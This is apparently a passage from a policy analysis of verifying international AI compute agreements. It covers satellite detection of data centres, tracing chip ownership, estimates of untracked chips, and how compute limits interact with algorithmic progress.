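Like tariffs, chip taxes, cloud cutoffs and export controls depend on detection. A government cannot tax chips it does not know about, and a cloud provider will not disconnect a customer unless it has reason to suspect a violation. Export controls can slow other countries without proof of a breach, but they fail if nobody notices that chips are being diverted. Every draft therefore depends on knowing where the chips are and how they are being used.

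Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts:

1. Inspectors must make sure that chips in monitored data centres are not used to break the agreement.
2. They must bring every newly made chip into a monitored data centre.
3. They must find chips that already exist outside the system.

They expect the first two to remain manageable even if an agreement has to cover quite small amounts of compute. Inspectors can cut the power to a known data centre, and few factories make new chips. They expect finding hidden capacity to fail first, because small sites leave fewer traces and there are many more buildings to check.

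Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This limit comes from one open study, in which software recognised every sampled data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine satellite images with other information. Sites would be harder to find if a state deliberately hid them, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

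Investigators can also use sales and company records to look for chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

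Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and those it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Plan A's figure of 99 per cent does not conflict with these numbers, because it refers to compute that governments could declare, but it assumes that they would. Even if governments tracked 98.5 per cent of today's chips, the share given in one summary of the plan, about 300,000 would remain untracked.

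These gaps matter more when an agreement sets a lower limit. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. They would need about a month to reach 10^25, and eight years to reach 10^27, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Neither paper gives these times. A low limit obliges inspectors to search for much smaller sites, although passing the lowest limit once would not amount to a breakout, since developers had already trained models with more compute by 2025.

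A high limit is easier to police at first but becomes less safe as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^22 operations would be as useful in a little over four years as one of 10^24 is today. Hidden chips would wear out in the meantime, but probably not fast enough to compensate. Even if three-quarters of them failed within four years, better algorithms would let the rest do about 20 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would, reluctantly, restrict research as well as chips. Restricting research would ease the problem of detecting hidden chips, but it would also require detecting banned research, which is harder to see than a data centre.

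Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and how to respond to a detected violation. A provider can cut off rented compute on its own evidence, but an effective embargo needs many countries to act, so other governments would have to be persuaded. If the evidence came from American or Chinese intelligence, some governments would want to see it before giving up trade, and the agency that collected it might refuse to share it.
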